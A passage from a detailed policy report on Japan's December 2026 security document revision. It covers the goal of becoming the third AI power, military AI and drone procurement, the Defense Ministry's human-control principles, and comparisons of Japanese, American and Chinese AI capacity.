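The draft also includes no measure of rank and lists no rivals. A government that measured its rank by the number of robots in use would invest differently from one that measured it by the strength of its best general-purpose model.

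The reports also do not name a responsible minister, and several people could claim or disclaim responsibility. Minoru Kiuchi is in charge of the growth strategy, Economy Minister Ryosei Akazawa's ministry pays for Noetra, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi chairs the AI headquarters. The National Security Secretariat wrote the August proposal, but its reported command role covers security ministries' use of AI, not the growth of an industry.

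The AI goal as reported contains nothing that can be checked, unlike the government's 2022 target for defence spending, which had a figure and a date. That may change, because a final text is longer than an outline and the government could put figures in the next AI Basic Plan. But if the final strategy contains only the reported phrase, ministries will use the goal mainly to argue for funding.

### The timetable to 18 December

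Takaichi promised in a policy speech on 5 October to revise the three documents by the end of the year. That was a year earlier than originally planned, according to an LDP article that 日本時事新聞 quoted. The existing strategy allows for revision before its ten years are up if officials expect important changes in the security environment.

By 12 November the government was aiming for a decision in mid-December, according to *安保３文書 概要判明* (2026) in Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the revision. On 4 December CCTV News reported a target of 18 December and expected the expert council to meet and finish its report in the week beginning 7 December.

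That schedule leaves at most 11 days between the council's report and the Cabinet's decision, which is long enough for minor wording changes but probably too short to rethink a policy. The LDP had also approved the economic security outline before the council finished. The council therefore influenced the AI goal mostly through its earlier meetings, especially the one in August.

Advance reports of the council's conclusions focus on nuclear weapons. Since 1967 Japan has had three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, not to make them and not to allow them into the country. CCTV News reported that the council is expected to call the principles an important basic idea for Japan's defensive policy and to note that some people want to discuss the third. CCTV did not report what the council would recommend on AI. The council's members disagreed in August about foreign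 models in critical systems, so a firm recommendation on that would be new.

The governing parties also have to agree. Negotiators from the LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin), met on 10 November, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm what they discussed. Phoenix TV expected them to argue over nuclear submarines, the non-nuclear principles and the size of the defence budget. Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy* reports that, in defence policy, the government was also considering a promise to work with the United States to strengthen Japan's "capabilities to deny" an attacker success.

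AI is not among the expected disputes. Jiji reported that the LDP had approved the AI goal but did not mention approval by Ishin. In June, Ishin had asked for a government cloud built on Japanese technology, which goes further than anything in the November reports, but a party that wants more domestic technology has little reason to oppose the goal. A dispute over submarines or nuclear weapons is more likely to delay it, because the government plans to adopt all three documents together.

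## September to December 2026: military AI in the same documents and the reactions

The Cabinet plans to adopt the AI goal on the same day as a large programme of military AI and drones. Most of that programme is in the other two security documents, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. On 23 September Kyodo News reported that full use of AI would be the core of the effort to strengthen Japan's defences, according to Sina's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026).

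### The plan for 52,000 unmanned systems

A week earlier Kyodo had described a draft of the Defense Buildup Program for fiscal 2027 to 2031. The government was considering buying about 52,000 unmanned systems, meaning aircraft, vessels and vehicles with no crew on board. 香港中通社's *日本未來5年擬購5.2萬台無人裝備* (2026) relayed Kyodo's figures:

| Type | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| Long-range attack drones | 10,000 |
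| Drones for intelligence and surveillance | 7,500 |
| Anti-ship drones | 1,300 |
| Underwater drones that can lay mines and fire long-range missiles | 200 |

These types account for only about 19,000 of the total. A military commentator on CCTV News expected the Ground Self-Defense Force, Japan's army, to get large numbers of small and medium-sized drones, which may make up much of the rest.

The draft puts spending on AI and unmanned systems at about 7 trillion yen over the five years (about $43 billion at the June exchange rate), six times the amount in the current program. Total defence spending could reach 70 to 80 trillion yen, up from 43 trillion, so AI and unmanned systems would account for roughly a tenth of the total.

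A person can steer a drone by radio without AI, but the Self-Defense Forces expect to shrink, so they could hardly spare a pilot for every drone. With AI, one operator could supervise many drones, and software could search their video for the few important minutes.

### Denial and "intelligentised warfare"

On 11 November officials told the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) that stronger denial capabilities would be a main principle of the new defence policy. Jiji Press's *(Update) Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) reports that the government wants adversaries to believe they would suffer significant damage if they invaded. This combines deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack would fail, with deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker in return.

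Japan would build up these capabilities with the United States. Japan Today reported that the National Defense Strategy would also call for more cooperation between the two countries' defence industries. Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, pointed out that Washington uses the same language about the first island chain, the line of islands off the Asian mainland that includes Japan and Taiwan.

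If an invasion fleet sailed towards one of Japan's south-western islands, surveillance drones and satellites would track the ships, and AI would combine their data with radar data and suggest which ships to hit first. Officers would choose the targets. The Ministry of Defense wants unmanned systems to absorb some of the enemy's fire while long-range missiles strike the fleet far from the coast. The ministry's main argument for using AI in command is that the defenders would have to do all this faster than the fleet could respond.

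Akahata also quotes the outline as saying that the government will strongly promote "intelligentised warfare". The term comes from Chinese military writing and means fighting in which AI helps to find targets, analyse information, make decisions and control machines. If the quotation is exact, the Japanese government is adopting for its own forces a term better known as a description of China's. The outline also mentions Maven, an AI program that the US military uses in command and control.

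The ministry had already listed AI first among nine priorities in its budget request of 31 August. It asked for money for:

- a system to help the joint command assess the battlefield and select targets
- an "AI Orchestrator", a platform that would connect several AI systems and let the ministry choose among them
- a "sovereign cloud" for highly secret data
- communications that would keep working under attack

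The ministry gave no costs for these projects, according to the Associated Press report *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China* (Yamaguchi, 2026). It left the amounts for many items open until the Cabinet had settled the three documents.

### Japan's rules on human control

Japan has declared that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The Defense Ministry repeated this on 27 November in its "Defense AI Vision", according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). The Vision builds on a July 2024 AI policy. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi had told the Diet in October that the ministry would revise that policy in light of the new security documents, according to Vesti's *Япония представит новую концепцию применения ИИ в сфере обороны* (2026), which cited the Japanese broadcaster TBS.

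The ministry set out five principles in the Vision:

1. Humans make the judgments and bear the responsibility.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly and within the law, including international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what armed forces may attack.
3. AI must be safe, reliable and transparent, and someone must be accountable for it.
4. The ministry must be able to keep using the technology and data it needs, and to decide for itself how to use them.
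5. Projects start from the needs of a mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

Under the first principle, people set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor it, and can intervene. The ministry is worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, so it will train staff to check an AI system's suggestions against other information. It also wants to keep testing systems after they enter service and to have a way to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

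The new wording is firmer than the old about human responsibility. The 2024 policy required only that humans be involved, according to InfoQuest's *กลาโหมญี่ปุ่นเปิดวิสัยทัศน์ ขยายใช้ AI ทางทหาร* (2026), a Thai report that drew on Kyodo. The ministry now writes that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", in the translation in The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026).

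It may also be looser about human oversight. The ministry wants to move from having people merely check what an AI produces to having them set its purpose and authority, supervise it according to the risk, and step in when necessary. That could strengthen control, because checking outputs one after another easily becomes a formality, but it could also mean that nobody approves each action separately.

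Suppose an officer sends twenty drones over a stretch of sea with orders to attack any landing ship there. The officer has chosen the area and the kind of target, and can call the drones back, but each drone picks its own ship. The pledge does not settle whether this is enough human involvement. 日本時事新聞 notes that the ministry has left decisions about which missions need human supervision, and at what stage, to later plans.

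Jamming makes the problem harder, because an officer who has lost the radio link can't call the drones back. The ministry says it will look for other ways to continue a mission when communications fail. If drones turned back whenever they lost the link, humans would stay in control, but an enemy could stop an attack just by jamming them.

Published accounts of the draft security documents do not mention any change to the pledge. The ministry repeated it two weeks after the LDP saw the outline, so the Cabinet is unlikely to drop it in December. But it is a statement of intent, so a later government could withdraw it without a vote in the Diet, and no treaty would prevent that. 日本時事新聞 reports that governments recently failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, and will keep drafting a text until 2028. The pledge also faces pressure from inside the coalition, where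 the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin) asked in June for large investments to prepare for weapons that act on their own.

### The Defense Ministry as a first customer

Procurement is the main link between the military plans and the economic goal. In its budget request, the Ministry of Defense described some defence spending as an investment in economic growth and promised to buy advanced technology early as an "anchor tenant". In property, an anchor tenant is a large shop that signs a lease before a shopping centre opens, which helps the developer borrow the money to build it.

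A young company that makes ship-recognition software could use a ministry contract in the same way. It could hire engineers and persuade investors before it had civilian customers, and later sell a version to ports or insurers. The ministry expects this to increase Japan's autonomy and indispensability, the two aims behind the AI goal. Members of the expert council had made a similar argument in June and August.

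The seven trillion yen over five years comes to 1.4 trillion a year. That is seven times the most that Noetra, the company building the state-funded foundation model, can expect from the state per year on average. But the money also has to pay for airframes, engines, explosives and underwater vessels, and Kyodo gave no separate figure for AI.

Foreign companies may also get the first orders. The ministry wants its targeting system soon, so it plans to build it with existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese technology. Yamaguchi reports that officials are considering American AI, Japanese AI or a combination. Starting with foreign technology makes sense given the urgency, but it helps Japanese developers less, because by the time they have a rival product, officers will have trained on the foreign one and arranged their data to suit it.

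The AI Orchestrator could reduce this problem. If it worked as planned, the ministry could give a Japanese model one task, such as translation, and add others as the model improved. Under a related rule in the Vision, officials must check whether they could take their data and specifications elsewhere when a contract ends. This is close to what council member Noriko Endo proposed in August, which was checking whether a substitute exists and how long a switch would take.

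However, the ministry does not promise to prefer Japanese products. The Vision states that autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan, and that the ministry will compare products on performance, safety and continuity of supply. *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (小島, 2026), a column for the technology site ASCII, argues that even the weaker aim of avoiding too much dependence on any one supplier will be hard to meet, because American companies dominate AI. Developers therefore have less assurance of sales to the ministry than the phrase "anchor tenant" suggests.

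#### Data, parts and reluctant companies

A council member warned in August that the ministry and the Self-Defense Forces were not used to handling data for AI. The Vision supports that complaint, since the ministry's most urgent early task is to make an inventory of its own data, recording each dataset's contents, manager, location, level of secrecy and update frequency. A company cannot train a model on ten years of radar tracks, for instance, if nobody knows which office holds them or whether outsiders may see them.

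The ministry also wants to stop staff from avoiding AI because they are unsure whether they may use it. One remedy is to place engineers alongside the units that will use a system. The engineers could learn, for example, that a radar operator's private notebook of false alarms contains the data needed for a model.

Experts told the Associated Press that fully Japanese drones would be difficult to develop because Chinese imports dominate the country's commercial drone market. China has also banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military since January, so a drone maker that depends on Chinese motors could lose its supply as soon as it won a defence contract.

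Companies are also reluctant to do defence work. Yamaguchi reports that dozens have left the Japanese defence industry over the past few decades because of poor profits, uncertain prospects and fear for their reputations. Steady orders would help with profits and planning, but they would not reduce the reputational risk for an AI company whose hospital customers might object to its work on weapons.

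### Domestic objections

Most published criticism of the revision is about missiles, drones and money. Some of it is about military AI, but none of the critics discussed here objects to the aim of becoming the third AI power, partly because most of them wrote before Jiji reported the goal on 25 November.

Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, says the constitution prohibits counterstrike capability, the ability to hit military targets inside an attacker's territory. In Article 9, Japan renounces war and says it will not maintain "war potential". Governments have long read the article as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defence, and have argued that this can include a strike on an enemy's missile base. The Communist Party rejects this reading. According to Akahata, the November outline describes the capability as barely begun and calls for more and better missiles and submarines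 to launch them.

This objection would apply equally to a missile that officers aimed without AI. Akahata treats AI as one part of the build-up. It has also highlighted the cost. On 4 November it reported that two unnamed people had told Reuters about the plan for 70 to 80 trillion yen.

Critics in the Japanese media also objected to military AI itself, arguing on 5 September that it could lead to excessive force and so breach the exclusively defence-oriented policy, according to Sina's *日本将AI用于军事 日媒批其或违背"专守防卫"原则* (2026). That policy allows Japan to use force only after it is attacked, and only as much as it needs. An error by a targeting system could break both conditions. If software mistook an exercise for the start of an invasion, and officers had a minute to decide, Japan might fire first. The ministry's training against automation bias is meant to prevent this, but it works only if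 officers have time to look at other evidence.

Tansa, the investigative news organisation, accuses the military, industry and the media of collusion on the expert council, and thinks the revision is leading towards national mobilisation. Company and media executives do sit on the council, but that alone does not show that their interests changed its advice.

### Beijing's charges and Tokyo's case

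Chinese state media have gone much further. People's Daily's *Japan's security document revisions signal accelerated military expansion* (2026), a June commentary on the LDP's proposals, calls them "neo-militarism" and a plan for offensive expansion. It mentions AI only in passing, as an example of new forms of warfare, but lists the growing drone force among Takaichi's moves to expand the military. China's commerce ministry similarly accused Japan of "remilitarization" when it put Japanese companies on its export control lists.

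After Kyodo's report on drones, the commentator on CCTV News argued that the planned equipment was offensive because long-range drones could strike targets hundreds of kilometres away and underwater drones could secretly lay mines near other countries' ports. Both uses are technically possible, but underwater drones could also mine the approaches to a Japanese island, so the equipment alone does not show how Japan means to use it.

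Chinese analysts quoted in the Global Times doubted that Tokyo could pay for such a large programme and warned that the Japanese public would suffer the consequences (Zhang, 2026, *Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions*). Japan's finance ministry has given some support to the doubts about funding by drawing the expert council's attention to interest payments on the national debt.

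China Military Online's *Japan pushes security policy revision to systematically advance "remilitarization"* (2026) appeared on 1 December, after the news of the AI goal, but does not mention AI. Its author, Lu Hao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, focuses on preparations for a long war, such as ammunition depots and state ownership of arms production lines. Lu sees these as a step towards the kind of total mobilisation that preceded Japan's wars of the last century. The draft program would in fact set aside about 10 trillion yen for sustained operations, and aim first for enough supplies to fight for a year.

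The Japanese government argues that such preparations prevent wars. In the budget request, the Ministry of Defense wrote that the ability to hold out in a long conflict would help deter an invasion, and cited Ukraine. It also pointed to China's activity. Chinese aircraft carriers entered the Pacific five times in 2025, compared with twice in 2022, and their aircraft made about 1,460 take-offs and landings there, up from about 320.

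At a meeting on intelligence reform on 28 September, Prime Minister Takaichi also pointed to the military build-up in China and North Korea, and to Russia's closer ties with both, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *インテリジェンス機能の強化に関する有識者会議* (2026). She concluded that Japan needed better intelligence. The carrier figures are good evidence that China is operating more often near Japan, but they don't show that 52,000 unmanned systems are the right response.

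On 15 November, The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026) reported that some analysts had warned the revision could lead to escalation. This could happen even if neither government wants a war. If Japan buys 10,000 attack drones to deter an invasion, Chinese planners have to consider what those drones could do to Chinese bases, and may buy more missiles. Japanese officials would then count those missiles as further evidence of the Chinese build-up. Faster targeting on both sides would also leave less time in a crisis to check whether a report of an attack was true.

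## Late 2026: Japan's AI compared with that of the United States and China

Japan's civilian and military AI plans both start from a weak position. In late 2026 Japan was far behind China on most measures of AI, and China was well behind the United States in computing power and investment. Japan did much better in patents and in the materials and machines that chip factories need. Many of the newest international figures are for 2024 or 2025, before the government drew up its investment plan.

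### Who makes the leading models

American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea was next with five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Japan probably had none, since it is not on the report's chart. But the chart covers only selected places, which account for at most 89 of the year's 95 models, so some of the rest could be Japanese.

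Stanford took the list from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advance the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. This method favours large general models from well-known companies, so an excellent model that inspects car parts in Nagoya could be left off the list.

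The writer Dror Poleg added up the computing power used to train each year's notable models in Epoch's database. By August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it, leaving very little for Japan and other countries.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable public models. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In May 2023 the American lead had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. Quartz notes that the margin has widened and narrowed since February 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American ones.

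Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April, which made the March figure out of date. A difference in scores is also a poor measure of how long the second country would need to catch up. The American commander's estimate of a lead of about six months, which Defence Minister Koizumi passed on in April, is easier to interpret. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they too are some months behind the frontier. Japanese developers can download these models, which are much better than the ones Japan makes.

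### What Japanese developers have built

Several Japanese organisations train language models from scratch, starting with random parameters and choosing all the data themselves. Others take a foreign open-weight model and improve its Japanese.

| Developer | Model | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-jp, a project led by the National Institute of Informatics | LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | From scratch |
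| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 100B (2024) | From scratch |
| SoftBank, through its subsidiary SB Intuitions | Sarashina2 (2024) | From scratch |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2 (2025) | From scratch |
| Sakana AI | EvoLLM-JP (2024) | A combination of existing open models |
| Institute of Science Tokyo and partners | Llama 3.3 Swallow (2025) | Further training of Meta's Llama |

Training from scratch usually produces a weaker model for the same money, because the developer has to pay to train general abilities that published models already have. But the developer knows what data went in and keeps the skills to train a replacement if foreign companies stop releasing weights. NTT also kept tsuzumi 2 small. At 30 billion parameters, it can run on a single AI chip, which suits hospitals and town halls that want to keep their data on site.

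Some of the best-known results are from 2024 and measure performance in Japanese. In December of that year, the National Institute of Informatics reported that its 172-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Preferred Networks reported a stronger result the same year: its PLaMo 100B scored above GPT-4, then about a year and a half old, on Jaster, a collection of Japanese language tasks. If these results are representative, Japanese models were one and a half to two years behind American ones in Japanese.

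The lag in general ability was probably longer. Jaster consists largely of short tasks, which developers can tune a model for more easily than for programming jobs that take hours. Most widely used international tests are in English, mathematics or programming, where skill in Japanese does not help. A model at GPT-4's level would also be far behind the best models of late 2026.

This may not matter much to the ministry in Tokyo that sorts benefit claims. It needs a model that reads Japanese forms accurately, and a modest one may be enough. But reading forms well would do little to raise Japan's place in an international ranking of AI powers, and a Japanese company that needs a model to find flaws in its software would still choose a foreign one.

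### Computing power by location and by owner

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China. The estimate relies mainly on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including Japan, share the remaining 18% or so.

An older count, for May 2025, covers Japan more directly. The United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of known AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. Epoch AI described the role of Japan, Germany and France as marginal, although all three had been leaders in traditional supercomputing. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, for example, runs on general-purpose processors that suit weather models and physics better than training large AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies have replaced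 governments and universities as the main owners of AI supercomputers. Epoch's 2025 ranking put Japan behind the European Union and Norway, according to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*.

China's share varies with the method. It was 15% of known clusters in May 2025 and about 10% in the customs data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% by ownership at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

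China is also behind in data centre size and AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that only three of the 60 or so very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

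China has therefore stayed within months of the best American models with perhaps a seventh of the computing power. This is encouraging for Japan because it shows that good engineers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But China still has enough computing power to train large models, and several of its companies do so repeatedly. Japan would have to manage with much less.

#### Foreign companies' machines in Japan

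An Amazon-owned chip in Osaka counts as Japanese by location and American by ownership. The distinction affects a large part of the market because, according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These companies are also building in Japan. In January 2024 Amazon's cloud division announced that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen in the country by 2027, more than twice the maximum the state may pay for Noetra's foundation model. Such sites give Japanese customers faster service and would raise Japan's position in a ranking by location. They would increase its autonomy less, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

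Japan looks much closer to China by number of data centres. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 449 in China and 222 in Japan in 2025, but warns that the count ignores size, computing capacity and how much of a site is in use. The list has more data centres in Germany than in China because it counts a small server building in Frankfurt the same as a giant site in Inner Mongolia.

### Money

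Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the country's AI spending, because the state also invests public money in AI and other favoured industries through government guidance funds.

According to the previous edition of Stanford's survey, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and about $0.9 billion in Japan. In 2025, American investment rose to about 2.6 times that amount, and Chinese investment grew by about a third. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, Japanese companies were also spending more on AI development, but not enough to keep up.

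This measure understates Japan's AI spending in two ways. It covers only investment in private companies, so it misses what large listed manufacturers spend on AI in their own laboratories. It also assigns the money to the country where the recipient is based, so the tens of billions of dollars that SoftBank has invested in OpenAI count as American. Japan has plenty of capital for AI, but its largest technology investor has sent much of it abroad.

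The gap in public spending is smaller. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, or roughly $1.7 billion a year. Japan's state funding for Noetra alone could average about $1.2 billion a year. The American average does not show any recent growth, and the two amounts pay for different things, but the scale is comparable. Japan's public spending cannot, however, make up for a shortfall in private investment of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

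AI sales also matter because they help fund the next round of development. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a company with a nearly equal model may therefore struggle to finance the next one. A Japanese developer with a weaker model and a smaller home market would find this even harder.

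### Researchers

The United States had 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, and Japan had 6,280, according to Stanford HAI. The figures come from the company Zeki, which identifies people by their visible work, such as papers, datasets and new models. Zeki does not cover China, so the figures cannot be used to measure how far Japan is from second place. They may also miss some Japanese engineers, such as those who improve factory robots but publish nothing.

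The American total is about 35 times Japan's. Japan has about five such people for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. Women make up 17.5% of the Japanese group and 27.7% of the American one. Recruiting more women is one way Japan could enlarge its workforce without attracting people from abroad.

In 2025, as many leading AI researchers and inventors left Japan as moved there, on a rolling 12-month average. The United States had a net gain of 26 on the same measure, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. This decline gives Japan an opportunity, because people who would once have gone to California may now consider other places, but so far Japan has not gained from it.

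China is also recruiting. The National Security Secretariat cited press reports in August that China's Qiming programme offers generous terms to founders, researchers and people with doctorates from leading foreign universities. Japan could lose people it has trained, since many of its doctoral science students are Chinese.

### Papers and patents

According to Stanford HAI, China produced 17.8% of the world's English-language AI papers in 2024 and the United States produced 7.3%. American authors contributed to 46 of that year's 100 most-cited papers and Chinese authors to 41. Japan is not on the chart of the ten leading places for these most-cited papers, where the lowest total is four. About 39% of all AI papers that year had no identifiable country, so the national shares are approximate.

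Among the general measures of AI, Japan does best on patents. It received 4.30 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, close to the American figure of 4.68 but below China's 6.95. China also has about eleven times as many people, so it received about 98,000 patents in total, compared with roughly 5,300 for Japan.

Citations by later inventors suggest that a patented invention was useful. Among AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, American ones received 51.9% of these citations, Chinese ones 29.8% and Japanese ones 6.9%. Japan ranked third, ahead of South Korea and Europe.

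The figure covers 15 years, so it reflects Japan's past strength as well as its present position. Inventors in every country also tend to cite patents from home, which helps countries that file many of them. But only 32% of Japanese AI patents remained uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones, so Japan's third place is not due only to the number of patents it files. Patents are also a poor measure of work on current language models, because many of the ideas behind those models are in papers and published software.

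### Use by people and companies

The government compared the share of people in Japan who used generative AI in fiscal 2024 with the shares in the United States and China. Japan's share had roughly doubled by February 2026, but without a newer comparison of all three countries by the same method, it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

A summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) puts generative AI use in the United States at 28.3%, 24th in the world, while the Japanese government's comparison puts it at 68.8%. Both figures could be right, because a person who tried a chatbot once has "used" generative AI but would not count in a study of regular users. In the government's comparison, Japan was more than 40 percentage points behind the United States, a gap larger than the entire American rate in the Stanford figure. Economy Minister Akazawa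 wanted Japan to have the world's highest rate of AI use, but that would mean little until the government chose a definition of use.

Japanese companies were closer to their American and Chinese competitors in AI use. Japan's communications ministry reported in its 2025 white paper that 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI in some part of their work in fiscal 2024, the same year as the older survey of individuals, against 90.6% of American and 95.8% of Chinese companies. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts use among organisations worldwide at 88%. In these surveys, a company whose staff use AI to translate a few emails counts the same as one that uses it to run its warehouses.

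Downloads of open models show which models developers choose, and the evidence is better for the United States and China than for Japan. Stanford HAI used data on the 200 most-downloaded models each week on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads on the site. American developers lost share after 2023, mostly to users who name no employer or country. The National Security Secretariat based its finding that American and Chinese models were about even on a later Hugging Face report. A Chinese model downloaded in Tokyo adds to China's total, so the measure shows whose models people want, wherever they use them.

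### Chip materials, equipment and sensors

Japan is strongest in parts of the AI supply chain that most AI users never see. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers with 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and lists which countries have a supplier or production site for each element. American and Chinese companies are present in several elements of nearly every layer. Japanese companies are also present in many layers, but in fewer elements of each.

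This count measures breadth but not market share. A small supplier that customers could quickly replace and a company without which production would stop each count as one position for their country. Japan has several companies of the second kind, including its makers of photoresist and silicon wafers, which hold more than half of their world markets.

Japan's shares can be even higher in narrower markets. According to PolicyRisk's *Japan*, a page on American dependence on imports, Japan supplies 97% of the blank masks for the most advanced method of printing chips, and 78% of a film that insulates the connections inside chip packages. The page also lists what seems to be the same film at 60%, so its figures are only rough. Sony makes about half of the world's image sensors by value, and robots and self-driving cars depend on such sensors to see.

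No one can make the leading AI chips without materials of this kind, so they come closer than anything else in Japan to the government's idea of indispensability. But Japan does not make the finished chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, mostly to American designs, as Stanford HAI notes. Stopping photoresist sales would hurt TSMC first, and then the American companies whose models and chips Japan needs. A threat to stop sales would be most useful against China, but China is trying to develop its own materials.

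Policy documents often omit such products. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents from around the world and found that a third of the elements were never mentioned, while four familiar subjects, including subsidies and data, made up about a third of all references. Japan does better than most because its policies focus particularly on equipment.

### Are Chinese companies overtaking Japan in robots?

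Japan made 46% of the world's industrial robots in 2022, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Chinese factories installed the most industrial robots in 2024, about 295,000 of the 542,000 installed worldwide, while Japanese factories installed 44,500 and American ones 34,200.

Chinese buyers used to rely on foreign suppliers, many of them Japanese. In 2024, for the first time, Chinese manufacturers sold more robots in China than foreign ones did. They had 57% of the market, up from about 28% a decade earlier. They sold roughly 168,000 robots there, or 31% of those installed worldwide that year, not counting exports. If the trend has continued, Chinese manufacturers have probably caught up with Japanese ones in the number of robots sold, or soon will.

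Japan's position in robotics is stronger in value and quality than in the number of robots sold. A robot that welds car bodies for years without stopping costs more than a simple arm that moves boxes, and buyers who need high precision still buy from companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa, which also have decades of experience with customers' production lines. However, a manufacturer that sells many cheap robots learns from each of them and can use the income to move into products that are harder to make.

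Chinese companies are further ahead in humanoid robots, and shipped most of the world's supply in 2025. The numbers were small, and many of the robots went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, so early sales do not show who will dominate the market. But every robot in real use can provide the training data on which the Japanese government's plan depends. China installs more than six times as many new industrial robots each year as Japan, so it could collect this data faster if its factories share it.

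Japan aims for more than 30% of the world market for AI robots in 2040. That would be a smaller share than it had of industrial robot production in 2022, but of a much larger market. Japanese manufacturers would also have to compete with Chinese companies, which have the world's largest home market and ready access to the rare earth magnets that China has withheld from Japan.

### The distance between second place and Japan

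The last column of the table divides China's figure by Japan's. A ratio of ten means that China has ten times as much.

| Measure | United States | China | Japan | China ÷ Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | None on the chart | Not calculable |
| AI computing power supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | Part of the remaining 18% | Unknown |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $0.9 billion | 10 |
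| Data centres of any size, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 222 | 2 |
| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | Not covered | 6,280 | Unknown |
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.68 | 6.95 | 4.30 | 1.6 |
| Citations of AI patents granted 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| People who had used generative AI, fiscal 2024 | 68.8% | 81.2% | 26.7% | 3 |
| Companies using generative AI, fiscal 2024 | 90.6% | 95.8% | 55.2% | 1.7 |
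| New industrial robots, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | 44,500 | 6.6 |
| World photoresist market | At most 22% | At most 22% | 78% | Below 0.3 |

China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's, so a China-to-Japan ratio of about four or five means that Japan does roughly as well as its size would suggest, as it does in patent citations. Japan is well behind for its size in private investment, where the ratio is ten, and especially in notable models. The measures for patents per person and use of AI already adjust for population or for the number of companies, so their lower ratios do not mean that Japan is close to China in total.

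Japan is unlikely to come close to China in total investment within the ten years that the new security strategy will probably cover. To close a tenfold gap in that time, Japanese investment would have to grow about 26% a year faster than Chinese investment. A few large deals could produce such growth for a year or two from Japan's base of $0.9 billion, but Japan would have to sustain it for a decade.

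If "next to the United States and China" means third place, the goal does not require this. A country with a tenth of China's investment is third as long as every country other than the United States and China has less. If Japan doubled its investment while China's stayed the same, it would still have only a fifth as much, and its rank would change only if it passed another country. The figures for China therefore measure how far Japan is from the leading group, but not whether it is third.

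## Late 2026: the other contenders and how third place could be measured

South Korea is already competing with Japan to become third in AI. India, Singapore, Britain, South Korea and Sweden have each placed third in at least one recent ranking. Japan came ninth in the last two editions of Stanford University's ranking, one of the best known.

### South Korea's top-three goal

The South Korean government wants to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. On 28 November 2026, three days after Jiji Press reported Japan's aim, President Lee Jae Myung promised to make South Korea "a leading country that sets global standards", according to Prokerala's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead global AI race* (2026). Lee was attending the groundbreaking for a 2.4-gigawatt data centre campus in the eastern city of Donghae. The first half should open in 2029, and the project could cost up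 to 120 trillion won (about $90 billion).

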